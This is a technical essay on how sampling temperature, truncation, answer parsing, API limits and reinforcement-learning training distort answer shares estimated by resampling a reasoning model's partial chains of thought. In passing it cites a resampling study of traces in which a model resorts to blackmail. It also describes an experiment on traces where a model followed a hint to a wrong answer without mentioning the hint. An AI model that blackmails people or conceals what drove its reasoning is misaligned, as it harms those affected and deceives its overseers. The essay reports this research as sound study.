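These results show that the answer distribution is still useful for flagging doubtful solutions when the temperature changes. They are weaker evidence about credences, because doubling every entropy would leave almost all the monotone solutions monotone, and Zhao does not report how the entropies or shares themselves changed. The number of completions affected the monotone proportion more than the temperature did. The proportion was 84 per cent with 3 completions per step, 74 per cent with 5 and 70 per cent with 10.

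Zhao chose T = 0.7 for the main experiment, arguing that lower temperatures understate the model's uncertainty and higher ones add unrelated noise. But T = 1 uses the model's own probabilities, and the experiment doesn't show that the uncertainty at T = 0.7 is more accurate.

### Greedy and sampled completions

*Beyond the Last Answer* (Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem, 2025) compared greedy and sampled completions of the same partial reasoning. Seven open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters generated the original reasoning traces greedily on problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examinations. The researchers cut each trace at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", then had the model finish the reasoning from every cut, once greedily and once at T = 1 with top-p 0.95. For each problem, they compared the most common answer across the cuts with the final answer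 of the original trace.

Taking the most common answer raised accuracy by up to 13.3 percentage points on the 2024 problems and 10 points on the 2025 problems. Gains were slightly larger or more frequent with sampled completions. Each year's examination has only 30 problems, so one problem equals 3.3 points and the largest gain was four problems. Accuracy fell in a few cases, by two problems for one model with greedy completions and by one problem for another with sampled completions.

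The experiment shows that partial reasoning contains useful information about the answer, even with greedy completions. But a single greedy completion gives one answer a share of 1, so all the variety in the greedy results comes from the different cuts. Pooling the answers mixes distributions from different prefixes. If we cut the toy example's greedy trace before and after *a*, the pooled greedy share of X is 1. At T = 1, the expected pooled share is (0.33 + 0.55) / 2 = 0.44, which is not the share of X at either cut.

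Estimating how much temperature changes a model's credence would require sampling many completions from each prefix under both settings. Hammoud and colleagues did not need that many because they wanted a better answer to each problem rather than the distribution of answers at each prefix.

### Level accuracy and changing answers

Moderate changes in temperature often have little effect on accuracy. In *The Path of Least Resistance* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model answered the 500 competition problems of MATH500 at five temperatures from 0.2 to 1, and majority voting scored between 88.0 and 89.4 per cent at every temperature. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared greedy decoding with T = 0.6 and top-p 0.95 on two model-task pairs, using 60 questions and three samples per question. Accuracy differed by at most 7 points between the two settings.

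One reason is that, for many benchmark questions, nearly every reasoning path leads to the same answer, so changing the probabilities of the paths hardly affects how often that answer appears. In one of those two combinations, all three samples agreed on 93 per cent of the questions.

Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, compared temperatures on individual questions. They ran four Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on five benchmarks of mathematics, programming and social reasoning. They drew 1,024 traces per question at each temperature from 0.1 to 1.2, in steps of 0.1, plus one greedy trace. Average accuracy was nearly the same at every temperature, but some hard questions were solved only at certain temperatures. Counting a question as solved if any trace at any temperature got it right gave a score 7.3 points higher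 than using T = 0.6 alone.

Some of that gain comes from drawing about twelve times as many traces. Wu and colleagues therefore drew 13,312 traces at T = 0.7 from the 4-billion-parameter model on the 2025 mathematics examination. After a judge model rejected answers that looked like lucky guesses, they found no more valid solutions than with 1,024 traces. Spreading the traces over different temperatures solved two more of the 30 problems. This supports the claim that temperature matters for some questions, though the evidence comes from only a few problems.

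Their main example is weaker evidence. The model had to count how many times sin(7π sin 5x) equals zero between 0 and 2π. It answered correctly in 2 of 1,024 traces at T = 0.7 and in none at T = 0.9. Chance could easily produce this difference. If the true rate were 1 in 1,024 at both temperatures, a batch of 1,024 traces would contain no correct answer 37 per cent of the time and at least two 26 per cent of the time.

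Such differences are tiny for a credence. A share of 2 in 1,024 is about 0.002, which an estimate from 100 rollouts would usually miss. Wu and colleagues also plotted each question's accuracy at one temperature against its accuracy at another, and described the easy and medium questions as lying near the diagonal, where the two accuracies are equal. This is some evidence that the correct answer's share is fairly stable across temperatures on individual questions as well as on average. The comparison does not show what happens to the shares of wrong answers, and like the forecasting sweep, it covers rollouts that start from the question rather than partway through the reasoning.

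### When high temperature breaks the text

Accuracy can fall sharply above T = 1. La Rosa tested thirteen open models with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters on GSM8K and on MMLU-Pro, which has ten-option multiple-choice questions. Each test used 50 questions, with three rollouts per question at each temperature. When T rose from 0.7 to 1.3 without truncation, six models lost 17 to 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, and the other seven lost at most 10.

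The lost answers did not become wrong answers. In the six fragile models, the proportion of rollouts that hit the length limit or gave no readable answer rose by 26 to 78 points, while the proportion that finished with a wrong answer stayed level or fell. Llama-3.1-8B was among the worst affected:

| Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro, no truncation | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | T = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48% | 38% | 10% |
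| Rollouts that hit the length limit | 11% | 22% | 86% |

Some of these rollouts begin with sensible reasoning, then turn into strings of unrelated words that continue until the limit. A longer solution has more places where an unlikely token can derail the text. MMLU-Pro solutions are about twice as long as GSM8K solutions, and most of the fragile models lost much more accuracy on MMLU-Pro. The loss also depends on how a model is trained after pretraining. Hermes-3 and Llama-3.1-8B share a base model but were trained differently afterward, and Hermes-3 lost half as much accuracy on MMLU-Pro.

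Llama-3.1-8B had begun to lose accuracy by T = 1, while the other twelve models largely kept theirs. A researcher who samples the untruncated T = 1 distribution from a model like Llama-3.1-8B should expect a noticeable proportion of null answers.

Truncation recovered most of the accuracy lost at T = 1.3. For each combination of fragile model and benchmark on which La Rosa compared truncation rules, the best rule brought accuracy within six points of its level at T = 0.7. La Rosa picked the best rule after seeing the results, so a rule chosen in advance would probably recover less. At T = 1.3, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro, averaged over four levels of numerical precision, was 7.0 per cent without truncation, 16.0 with top-p 0.95, 26.8 with top-k 40 and 39.5 with min-p 0.05. Applying top-p before temperature instead of after raised accuracy from 16.0 to 37.5 per cent.

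The best result, 48.8 per cent, came from top-nσ, which keeps tokens whose logits lie within n standard deviations of the highest logit. Like Min-k, it keeps the same tokens at every temperature.

Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in long reasoning in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*. Six models answered competition mathematics problems in thinking mode, with up to 32,000 tokens per solution. At T = 1.3, accuracy was 27.4 per cent with top-p 0.95 and 40.2 per cent with top-nσ. Accuracy with top-nσ was similar at T = 1, at 39.6 per cent. In a separate test on generated text, raising T from 1 to 2 increased the median number of tokens that top-p 0.9 allowed at each step from 2 to about 90,000.

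A sampler can recover accuracy without recovering the answer distribution. In that test on generated text, top-nσ with n = 1 allowed a median of one token per step, so it left no choice at half the steps or more. Such a sampler can avoid gibberish and still remove every path to a minority answer. La Rosa also found no clear gain from truncation at T = 0.7 or T = 1 for the models that kept their accuracy. For those models, preventing collapse into gibberish is a poor reason to truncate when estimating a credence.

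### Dropping null answers

Null answers have different causes at different temperatures. La Rosa had a language model label a sample of outputs without being told the temperature or which model produced them. All eight of Llama-3.1-8B's length-limited outputs at T = 1.3 had become incoherent, while all eight at T = 0.7 were still reasoning coherently when they ran out of room. A larger limit would let the coherent rollouts reach an answer, but most of the incoherent ones would only produce more gibberish.

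Dropping either kind biases the estimate if some answers take longer to reach than others. In the toy example, where the shares are 0.33 for X and 0.67 for Y, suppose Y requires a long check, so the length limit cuts off 60 per cent of the rollouts that would have reached Y but only 10 per cent of those that would have reached X.

| 100 rollouts | Heading for X | Heading for Y |
|---|---|---|
| With no length limit | 33 | 67 |
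| Finished within the limit | 30 | 27 |
| Cut off | 3 | 40 |

After dropping the 43 null answers, a researcher would estimate X at 30/57, or 0.53. The leading answer has changed, although every finished rollout was read correctly. In general,

odds of X over Y after dropping = true odds × (chance that an X rollout finishes) / (chance that a Y rollout finishes)

Here a rollout that would end in X has a 0.9 chance of finishing before the cut-off, and any other rollout has a 0.4 chance, so dropping null answers multiplies the odds of X by 2.25. From the counts alone, we can tell only that the share of X is between 0.30 and 0.73, depending on which answers the cut-off rollouts would have reached.

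Temperature can produce the same bias without a tight length limit. Suppose X takes another 300 tokens to reach and Y another 900, and every token has a small chance of turning the rest of the text into gibberish. The share of X among the readable answers is 0.34 if that chance is 1 in 10,000, 0.47 if it is 1 in 1,000, and 0.62 if it is 1 in 500. Even if raising the temperature only made gibberish more likely, the estimate would shift towards the answer that takes less reasoning.

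If every rollout is limited to the same number of new tokens, the bias also changes along a base trace, because more of the Y rollouts finish when they start from later prefixes. A plot of the estimates would look as if the model were gradually becoming convinced of Y.

La Rosa's results show this kind of selection between questions. At T = 0.7, 60.5 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B's properly formatted answers on MMLU-Pro were correct. At T = 1.3, only 19 of 150 rollouts ended with a properly formatted answer, and 78.9 per cent of those answers were correct. Greedy decoding was equally accurate on the questions those 19 rollouts came from, with each question counted once per rollout. The 19 rollouts apparently came from easier questions, so dropping the null answers would make sampling at T = 1.3 look more accurate, even though most rollouts failed to produce a valid answer.

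Published experiments often set strict token limits. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) used a limit of 1,024 tokens, which cut off long solutions to competition problems. In three of its comparisons, every sample from every method gave a readable answer on only 84, 101 and 109 of 150 questions. Zhao allowed 150 tokens per completion and discarded those without a number. The median GSM8K solution in La Rosa's tests was 212 tokens, so many of Zhao's completions from early steps probably stopped before reaching an answer.

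### Fallback parsers

A program that extracts answers can also hide null answers by turning them into ordinary ones. La Rosa's parser searched for a sentence stating the final answer and, if there was none, took the last number on GSM8K or the last bracketed letter on MMLU-Pro. Incoherent text usually contains a number. At T = 1.3, 51 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K rollouts hit the length limit, yet the parser found an answer in nearly all of them. On MMLU-Pro it found none in 81 per cent of rollouts, so the same breakdown appeared as wrong answers on GSM8K and null answers on MMLU-Pro.

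Suppose 100 rollouts from a prefix give the answer 18 in 60 cases, 24 in 20 cases, and gibberish in the other 20. If the gibberish is recorded separately as null, 18 gets a share of 0.60 and null gets 0.20. A parser that takes the last number also gives 18 a share of 0.60, but it spreads the gibberish's 0.20 over up to 20 meaningless answers. This would raise the entropy of the answers and make the model seem to be considering many more possibilities than it is.

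Cutting off coherent reasoning at the length limit can cause a more systematic error. In the earlier problem about binary digits, a rollout might first calculate 20 and then start the check that leads to 19. If it reaches the limit soon after writing 20, a parser that takes the last number counts it as support for 20. Hammoud and colleagues used a language model to extract answers and told it to pick the most likely final number when the expected format was missing. That should avoid some simple extraction errors, but it still assigns an answer to a rollout that may not have reached one.

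A strict parser makes the opposite mistake and discards real answers. Of 26 outputs in La Rosa's sample that the parser could not read, 15 contained a clear answer in an unexpected form, such as a letter in bold type instead of brackets. Discarding these outputs biases the shares if the model formats some answers differently from others.

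## Default settings of reasoning models and the settings used in training

Researchers often take their sampling settings from a model's developer. Some have no choice, because the company that serves the model fixes the settings and rejects or ignores any others.

### What developers recommend

In July 2026 La Rosa looked up several default temperatures. The configuration file of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct sets 0.6, the llama.cpp engine sets 0.8, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's API references give 1.0. Mistral's model cards suggest 0.15. At that temperature, a branch that the model takes one time in five at T = 1 comes up about once in 10,000 draws.

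Most reasoning models released in 2025 came with recommended or default temperatures below 1. DeepSeek recommended T = 0.6 for R1, and Qwen3's thinking models default to T = 0.6, top-p 0.95 and top-k 20. In a choice between two tokens, Qwen3's settings remove the less likely one if its probability at T = 1 is below about 14.6 per cent.

DeepSeek has since moved to T = 1. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a guide to running that model, gives T = 1 and top-p 1 for the original release, which leaves the T = 1 distribution untruncated. For a later version, FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* gives T = 1 with top-p 0.95 for agentic work (tasks the model carries out with tools) and top-p 1 for everything else. DeepSeek's published scores for a newer model also use T = 1 and top-p 0.95, according to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*. At a fork between two options, top-p 0.95 removes the less likely one only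 if its probability is 5 per cent or less, and top-p 1 removes neither.

Developers recommend sampling settings to improve the quality of the output. DeepSeek's model card for R1 recommended a temperature of 0.6 to prevent endless repetition and incoherent text, and Qwen's card for Qwen3 warned that greedy decoding could cause repetition and poorer performance. Repetition is also a problem for resampling. Once a passage has repeated a few times, the most probable next token is usually the one that repeats it again, so a greedy rollout can loop until it hits the length limit and becomes a null answer. But a setting that avoids loops and scores well on benchmarks could still give answer shares far from the model's credences, and none of these recommendations was meant to prevent that.

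Some defaults change the prefix instead of the sampler. V4.1 Flash has a reasoning-effort setting from 1 to 100, which the software writes into the prompt as a line of text before the question. The label "high" means 75 on DeepSeek's service and 50 in vLLM, so two researchers who both report high effort may have given the model different prompts. If the user sets nothing, vLLM turns thinking on at effort 50. The model can then reach a small token limit while still reasoning and return an empty answer.

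Copying a server command from a benchmark can cause a more serious error. Many servers speed up generation with speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. With proper rejection, the output still follows the main model's distribution. One benchmark command in vLLM's instructions for V4.1 Flash instead makes the server accept draft tokens at a preset rate, because it is meant only to measure speed. Rollouts from a server started that way would not follow the model's probabilities at any temperature. The instructions include a switch that restores proper rejection.

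### Interfaces that fix the sampler

OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, requires developers to leave temperature, top-p and token probabilities out of a request whenever the model is reasoning. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so they don't accept these settings. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept them only with reasoning turned off. The restriction is older than GPT-6. In the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user posted an error message from GPT-5 nano stating that the model supports only the default temperature of 1.

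Anthropic tells developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude Fable 5.2, which always thinks before it answers. The earlier Claude Fable 5 allows only a temperature of 1 and a top-p of at least 0.99 but below 1, or no value for either, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*. At a temperature of 1, a top-p of 0.99 removes the less likely branch of a two-way fork only if that branch has a probability of 1 per cent or less, so developers can change the sampling very little.

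An interface that ignores a sampling setting is more likely to mislead a researcher than one that rejects it. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, the service accepts temperature, top-p and top-k settings in requests to Claude Sonnet 5, but they have no effect. A researcher who swept the temperature from 0.2 to 1 would get the same answer shares at every setting, apart from sampling noise, and could conclude that the model's credence is very stable.

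DeepSeek's own service also ignores temperature in thinking mode, but its treatment of top-p has changed. An older version of the documentation, DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, lists top-p among the settings with no effect. In the newer Chinese version, DeepSeek's *思考模式*, the Flash model accepts values from 0.95 to 1 and treats anything lower as 0.95. V4 Pro ignores the user's value and uses 0.95 if the request allows tool calls and 1 otherwise. Giving V4 Pro a calculator therefore changes the sampler as well as the prompt, and can prevent the model from sampling a branch with a 4 per cent probability.

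Resampling partway through a chain also requires access to the reasoning and a way to continue from it. OpenAI and Anthropic return summaries of the reasoning at most. Anthropic also blocks prefilling, which means supplying the opening of the model's reply for it to continue, and returns an error for requests that try it with Fable 5.2 or the two preceding Fable models. DeepSeek returns the full reasoning, but if a user sends it back in a request without tools, the service discards it. With tools, the earlier reasoning goes back into the context, followed by the result of the tool call, but the model then begins new reasoning, so users still can't resume a chain from an arbitrary point.

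A researcher can still ask these models the same question from the beginning many times and count the answers. This estimates the distribution of final answers before any reasoning has taken place, under the company's own sampler, which is the right distribution for predicting what the deployed system will say. The researcher can also ask the model to state probabilities or choose between bets. But nobody outside the company can measure how the share of each answer changes over a particular chain of reasoning.

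Pasting unfinished reasoning into the user's message and asking the model to continue is a poor substitute for resuming the reasoning directly, because the model reads the text as the user's and then starts its own reasoning from a different prefix. On some models, researchers can set the temperature if they turn reasoning off and ask the model to work through the problem in its visible answer. However, this tests the model in a mode it may have been trained to use differently from its reasoning mode.

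Some services give researchers more control over older models. The text-completion interface that AWS documents for DeepSeek-R1 accepts any text as its prompt, along with a temperature and a top-p of up to 1, so a researcher can end the prompt partway through a chain of reasoning and let the model continue. AWS warns that quality drops noticeably beyond 8,192 new tokens, although the interface accepts up to 32,768. Full control over a newer reasoning model generally requires downloading open weights and running them.

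### Settings in published resampling studies

Studies that resampled from partial reasoning relied on open weights or older interfaces, and each used its own settings. The last column of the table shows how much the settings can matter, using the earlier example of a model that has made a mistake leading to X and has five chances to correct it and answer Y, now with a probability of 0.15 each at T = 1. The column gives the share of Y under each study's rollout sampler, assuming that the software applies temperature before top-p.

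| Study | Rollout sampler | Base traces | Rollouts per prefix | Share of Y in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigelow and colleagues, *Forking Fast* | T = 1 | Greedy | 200 after each likely next token | 0.56 |
| Hammoud and colleagues, sampled version | T = 1, top-p 0.95 | Greedy | 1 | 0.56 |
| Macar and colleagues, blackmail study | T = 0.7, top-p 0.95 | Same sampler, ending in blackmail | 100 | 0.33 |
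| Bogdan and colleagues | T = 0.6, top-p 0.95 | Same sampler, one right and one wrong per problem | 100 | 0.24 |
| Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues | T = 0.7, top-p 0.9 | Same sampler | 16 | 0 |

The model and the prefix are the same in every row, but Y is the leading answer in two rows and impossible in another. The last row is so different because T = 0.7 raises the probability of the likelier branch at each fork from 0.85 to 0.92, so top-p 0.9 removes the other branch.

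Measures built on the shares inherit the difference. Bogdan and colleagues and Macar and colleagues score a sentence's importance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the answer distribution moves when the sentence is added:

importance = Σ (share before) × ln(share before / share after), summed over all answers

Suppose the model misses two of its five chances to notice the mistake during one sentence. That sentence's importance is 0.059 at T = 1, 0.036 at T = 0.7 with top-p 0.95, 0.026 at T = 0.6 with top-p 0.95, and 0 at T = 0.7 with top-p 0.9. A sentence that looks twice as important in one paper as in another may therefore have the same effect on the network's own probabilities. Comparing sentences within one study is safer, but the ranking can still depend on the sampler, because temperature and truncation affect some forks much more than others.

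The method in *Forking Fast* has a smaller inconsistency. Like the original Forking Paths Analysis, it skips next tokens with a probability below 5 per cent, but it applies no such cutoff to later tokens. In the earlier example, where one token has probability 0.5 and 25 words that start a check have 0.02 each, the method follows only the 0.5 token at that position. Rollouts from one token earlier would start a check half the time. The estimated shares could therefore jump at that point even though the model's answer distribution had barely changed.

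The sampler also affected which questions some studies examined. Bogdan and colleagues ran their model ten times on each of 1,000 problems and chose ten that it solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. They then dropped the part of each trace that followed the point where more than 98 per cent of the rollouts gave the same answer. With another sampler, some of those ten problems might have fallen outside the 25 to 75 per cent range, and others might have replaced them.

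Studies also differ in how they chose their base traces. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer. They picked traces that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, added longer and longer portions of each to a prompt without the hint, and drew 100 rollouts from each portion. The share of rollouts that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually as the portions got longer. They take this to mean that the hint nudges the reasoning at many small steps.

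However, the traces were selected by how they ended, so the hinted answer's share would also have risen along unhinted traces that reached the same wrong answer. The rise is informative because it was gradual instead of sudden, and a comparison with such unhinted traces would show how much of that pattern comes from the hint. The finding that the word "Wait" appeared 30 per cent less often in hinted reasoning does not have this problem.

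Another experiment in the same paper avoids selecting traces by outcome. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview a job applicant, generated 500 traces for each of eight prompts, and drew one rollout from each sentence. One rollout gives almost no information about its prefix, but averages over many similar sentences are reliable. Because the experiment includes every trace and uses the same sampler throughout, the sentences' expected effects on the decision average to zero. If a group of sentences consistently lowers the chance of an interview, as remarks that the applicant is overqualified do, its effect can therefore be detected as a departure from zero.

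### The sampler that earns the reward

Samplers also matter during training. Pretraining scores the network's T = 1 probabilities directly, without sampling any text, but reinforcement learning has to sample complete responses before it can score them. The usual algorithm for reasoning models is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report by DeepSeek-AI, describes a version of it.

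For each question, the software samples a group of responses from the current policy, the rule by which the model chooses tokens. It gives each response a reward, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and subtracts the group's average reward to get the response's score. If three of four responses are correct, the average is 0.75, so each correct response scores +0.25 and the wrong one −0.75. Training then makes the tokens in responses with positive scores more likely and those in responses with negative scores less likely.

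One batch of responses serves for several such steps, so the network soon differs from the version that wrote them. The algorithm corrects for this with a ratio at each token:

ratio = probability under the current network / probability when the token was sampled

Before any update, the ratio should be 1, but it isn't if the sampler and the training calculation use different temperatures. In the toy example, *a* has a probability of 0.6 at T = 1 and 0.663 at T = 0.6. If the rollouts use T = 0.6 and the training calculation uses T = 1, the ratio starts at 0.91 for *a* and 1.19 for *b*, as though the network had already changed. If the training calculation also divides the logits by 0.6, both ratios return to 1.

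With that correction, training improves the T = 0.6 distribution, and the T = 1 distribution changes only as a by-product, because samples from it are never rewarded. Suppose the T = 0.6 policy ends training with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 at some fork. At T = 1 the same network gives 0.854 and 0.146. A researcher sampling at T = 1 would see the second branch about one time in seven, although the T = 0.6 policy takes it one time in twenty.

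This supports the earlier objection that an argument from training can justify using the reinforcement-learning sampler as much as T = 1. The two are the same when the training rollouts use T = 1 without truncation. When they differ, earning the reward doesn't show what the model believes, because a policy can give good answers even when its answer shares are poor measures of confidence.

DeepSeek-AI sampled its training rollouts with top-p or top-k truncation so that extremely unlikely tokens would not become training targets. But the sampler then chooses from fewer tokens than the network being trained assigns probability to. If the network gives two possible next tokens probabilities of 0.96 and 0.04, top-p 0.95 always picks the first, so the ratio between the network's probability and the sampler's is wrong from the start.

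The remedy in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, called Keep Sampling Mask, records the tokens left after truncation at each step and applies the same restriction to the network during training. This makes both probabilities in the example equal to 1. DeepSeek-AI reports that combining the method with top-p sampling helped keep the model's language consistent.

When the restriction leaves only one token, that token's restricted probability is 1 whatever the logits are, so the reward has no direct effect on the network's output at that point. The 4 per cent branch is never sampled there, though its probability can still change because updates at other positions change the shared weights. If a branch falls below the cutoff during training, it can no longer be sampled or rewarded from that position. Untruncated T = 1 rollouts from such a model therefore include branches that reinforcement learning left untested.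 Those branches might reflect real doubt inherited from earlier training, or they might be leftovers that training would have removed if it had sampled them.

Matching the training sampler exactly may be impossible. DeepSeek-AI notes that the software that generates responses and the software that trains the network can compute different probabilities from the same weights. The difference is largest in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, because a small numerical discrepancy can send a token to a different sub-network. DeepSeek-AI found that recording the route taken during sampling and reusing it in training was crucial for stability. An answer share measured at T = 1 therefore depends on the software that generates the responses as well as on the weights, although for most prefixes this effect is probably small compared with that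 of changing the temperature.

Distillation trains a student model to predict text written by a teacher model, so the teacher's sampling settings affect the student's weights. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes training separate specialists in mathematics, programming and other fields, then using them to generate data for the final model. The student's log loss is lowest when its T = 1 probabilities match how often each token appears in that data, which depends on the teacher's sampler. If a teacher gives two branches probabilities of 0.86 and 0.14 at T = 1 but writes its data at T = 0.6 with top-p 0.95, only the first branch ever appears, and the student learns to take it nearly every time at T = 1. Sampling the student without truncation cannot recover the teacher's original probabilities.

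In the resampling literature, Bogdan and colleagues used a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and one of the two models in *Forking Fast* was also an R1 distillation. Running such a model at T = 0.6 may sharpen a distribution that the teacher's sampler had already sharpened.

### How training pushes answer shares towards 0 and 1

Rewarding correct answers makes the shares more extreme, even when rollouts are sampled at T = 1 without truncation. Suppose a model meets many questions that it cannot tell apart, and the right answer is Y for 67 per cent of them and X for the rest. After pretraining, its share for Y is 0.67, which matches its evidence. Always answering Y would be right more often and earn more reward, so training pushes the share towards 1.

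Only the penalty for moving away from the earlier distribution, the reference, holds the model back. Let β be the strength of that penalty. In the idealised case where training finds the best possible trade-off over whole responses, the solution is

new probability of a response ∝ reference probability × exp(average reward / β)

Responses that end in the same answer have the same average reward here, so the formula also applies to the answer shares. The average reward is 0.67 for Y and 0.33 for X, so the odds of Y over X grow by a factor of exp(0.34 / β).

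| Penalty strength β | Share of Y after training |
|---|---|
| No reward-based training | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 |
| 0.03 | Above 0.9999 |

The model has learned nothing new about which of these questions have the answer Y, but its T = 1 share has risen from 0.67 to nearly 1. The share now depends on β, which an engineer chose to make training work well. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that the best penalty strength varies by field, and that a weak penalty or none can improve performance in some fields, such as mathematics. Much of the resampling research has also been in mathematics.

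Actual training stops before it reaches this ideal. Once every response in a group earns the same reward, all the scores are zero and the question has no further effect. In groups of 16, this happens 19 per cent of the time when the share of correct answers is 0.9, and 85 per cent of the time when it is 0.99. The pressure therefore weakens as the share approaches 1, but it does not reverse.

A higher sampling temperature does not undo the effect. Per-token temperature would change the reasoning as well as the answers, so this example adjusts only the answer shares. With β = 0.1, restoring the share of Y from 0.98 to 0.67 requires raising the answer shares to an exponent of 0.17. For a group of questions where Y is right 99 per cent of the time and the share after pretraining was 0.99, the required exponent is 0.32. No single exponent recovers both shares, and the right one for a new question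 depends on the share the researcher is trying to find.

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues found a related pattern when they compared six pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions, which had further training to follow instructions and answer questions. Averaged over four sets of questions, the tuned versions had fewer competing answers, changed their leading answer less often and settled on one earlier. They were also more accurate, so some of the narrowing presumably reflects better reasoning. Training may also have concentrated probability on fewer answers without adding knowledge, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects. It also used T = 0.7 with top-p 0.9, which hides much of any uncertainty in either version.

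## Checking a setting against outcomes, forced answers and internal probes

Each sampler produces its own answer shares, and the shares alone cannot show which sampler comes closest to what the model believes. Researchers might be able to tell by checking whether the answers are correct, which answer the model gives when they cut its reasoning short, and which final answer they can predict from its internal activity.

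### Calibration on a set of questions

Suppose the leading answer has a share of 0.7 on each of 100 questions. The shares are calibrated if about 70 of those answers are correct, overconfident if only 50 are, and underconfident if 90 are. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which is computed by grouping questions into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of questions. If 60 questions have a share of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.75, and 40 others have a share and an accuracy of 0.6, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

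More than one set of shares can be calibrated on the same questions. Suppose half the questions are easy, with 90 per cent of the leading answers correct, and half are hard, with 50 per cent correct. Shares of 0.9 on the easy questions and 0.5 on the hard ones are calibrated, but so is a share of 0.7 on every question. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the share and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if not), is 0.17 for the shares that separate easy questions from hard ones and 0.21 for the constant share, and lower is better. The Brier score or the log loss is therefore a better measure for fitting a temperature to outcomes than the ECE alone.

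Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues fitted such a temperature in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). Their pretrained models gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions. Training on human feedback made the probabilities overconfident, and a single higher temperature corrected most of this overconfidence. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) also showed that calibration was good before post-training and worse afterward. In both cases the probabilities were for single answer tokens with no reasoning before them, so temperature acted on the answers directly.

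### Where sampled answers are calibrated

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extended the check to answers of any length. They drew 50 responses per question at T = 1, grouped them by meaning, and compared the share of the largest group with how often that group was correct. The questions came from two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or after a chain of thought, which gave more than 650 combinations.

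Base models, which have had only pretraining, were well calibrated in nearly every case when they answered without reasoning. Size made little difference, and even models with less than a billion parameters were well calibrated. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually toward overconfidence. In one family of 7-billion-parameter models, the base version and a version fine-tuned on example responses were better calibrated than a version also trained on preferences between responses.

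The proposed explanation starts from the log loss. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a base model gives its leading answer a share of 0.7 on questions where that answer is right only 60 per cent of the time. Its average loss is 0.696. Lowering the probability of every text that expresses the leading answer until the share is 0.6 would cut the loss to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining should make such an easy improvement. But the network has to make the adjustment from the first token onwards, so its internal state must already contain information about how likely it is to end up with that answer.

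When the model reasons before answering, it often cannot predict its final answer in advance, and the mechanism fails. On the mathematics problems, base models that were calibrated when they answered immediately became underconfident when they used a chain of thought. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the most common answer was almost always right but led the other answers by only a small margin. The researchers also trained a small add-on to predict a model's distribution of final answers from the question alone. Calibration was better where the add-on's predictions were more accurate.

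These results support T = 1 for a base model that answers directly. A reasoning model has had reward-based training and reasons before it answers, and both damage calibration. With a chain of thought, post-trained models tended to be underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the other mathematics set, which consists mostly of competition-level problems. Correcting the first error would require sharper shares, and correcting the second would require flatter ones. So if the best-calibrated temperature revealed a model's credences, that temperature would depend on how hard the mathematics was.

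This kind of underconfidence also shows that the share of rollouts reaching an answer can differ from how strongly the model believes that answer. A person who adds up a long column of figures ten times might get the same total seven times and, because of slips, three different totals the other times. That person would be far more than 70 per cent sure of the repeated total. The variation in totals reflects how often the person slips, and variation across rollouts of a long calculation can reflect how often a model does.

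### Calibration partway through a chain

Nakkiran and colleagues define a version of the answer share at a prefix as the probability that the model will finish with the answer that was most likely at the start. They use this definition in their proofs, but their calibration tests start from the question. Testing calibration at later prefixes has a problem that changing the temperature can't solve.

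Suppose the model that cannot tell its questions apart gets 100 of them, 67 with the right answer Y and 33 with X. Before reward-based training, its T = 1 share of 0.67 for Y is perfectly calibrated. If it then reasons about each question without learning anything useful, about 67 traces end in Y and 33 in X, whichever answer is right. About 45 of the Y traces and 11 of the X traces are correct. The final answers are therefore 56 per cent accurate, even though each has a share of 1 at the end of its trace.

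The shares were calibrated at the start and became badly overconfident, although the sampler never changed. Random draws had settled the answer, and the rollouts look the same whether evidence or chance settled it. Useful reasoning narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy, but a model that ever finishes with a wrong answer will be overconfident at the last prefix under every sampler. Changing the temperature there has no effect, because every continuation already gives the same answer. A researcher who fits a temperature to outcomes at late prefixes will mostly be compensating for this overconfidence.

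A related pattern appears in forced answers. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, stopped five open models after each tenth of their reasoning and read the probabilities of the answer letters. Accuracy rose as the reasoning went on, but so did confidence in both right and wrong answers. The gap in average confidence between right and wrong answers stayed about level on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and shrank for most models on MMLU-Pro.

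### Other results reported as calibration

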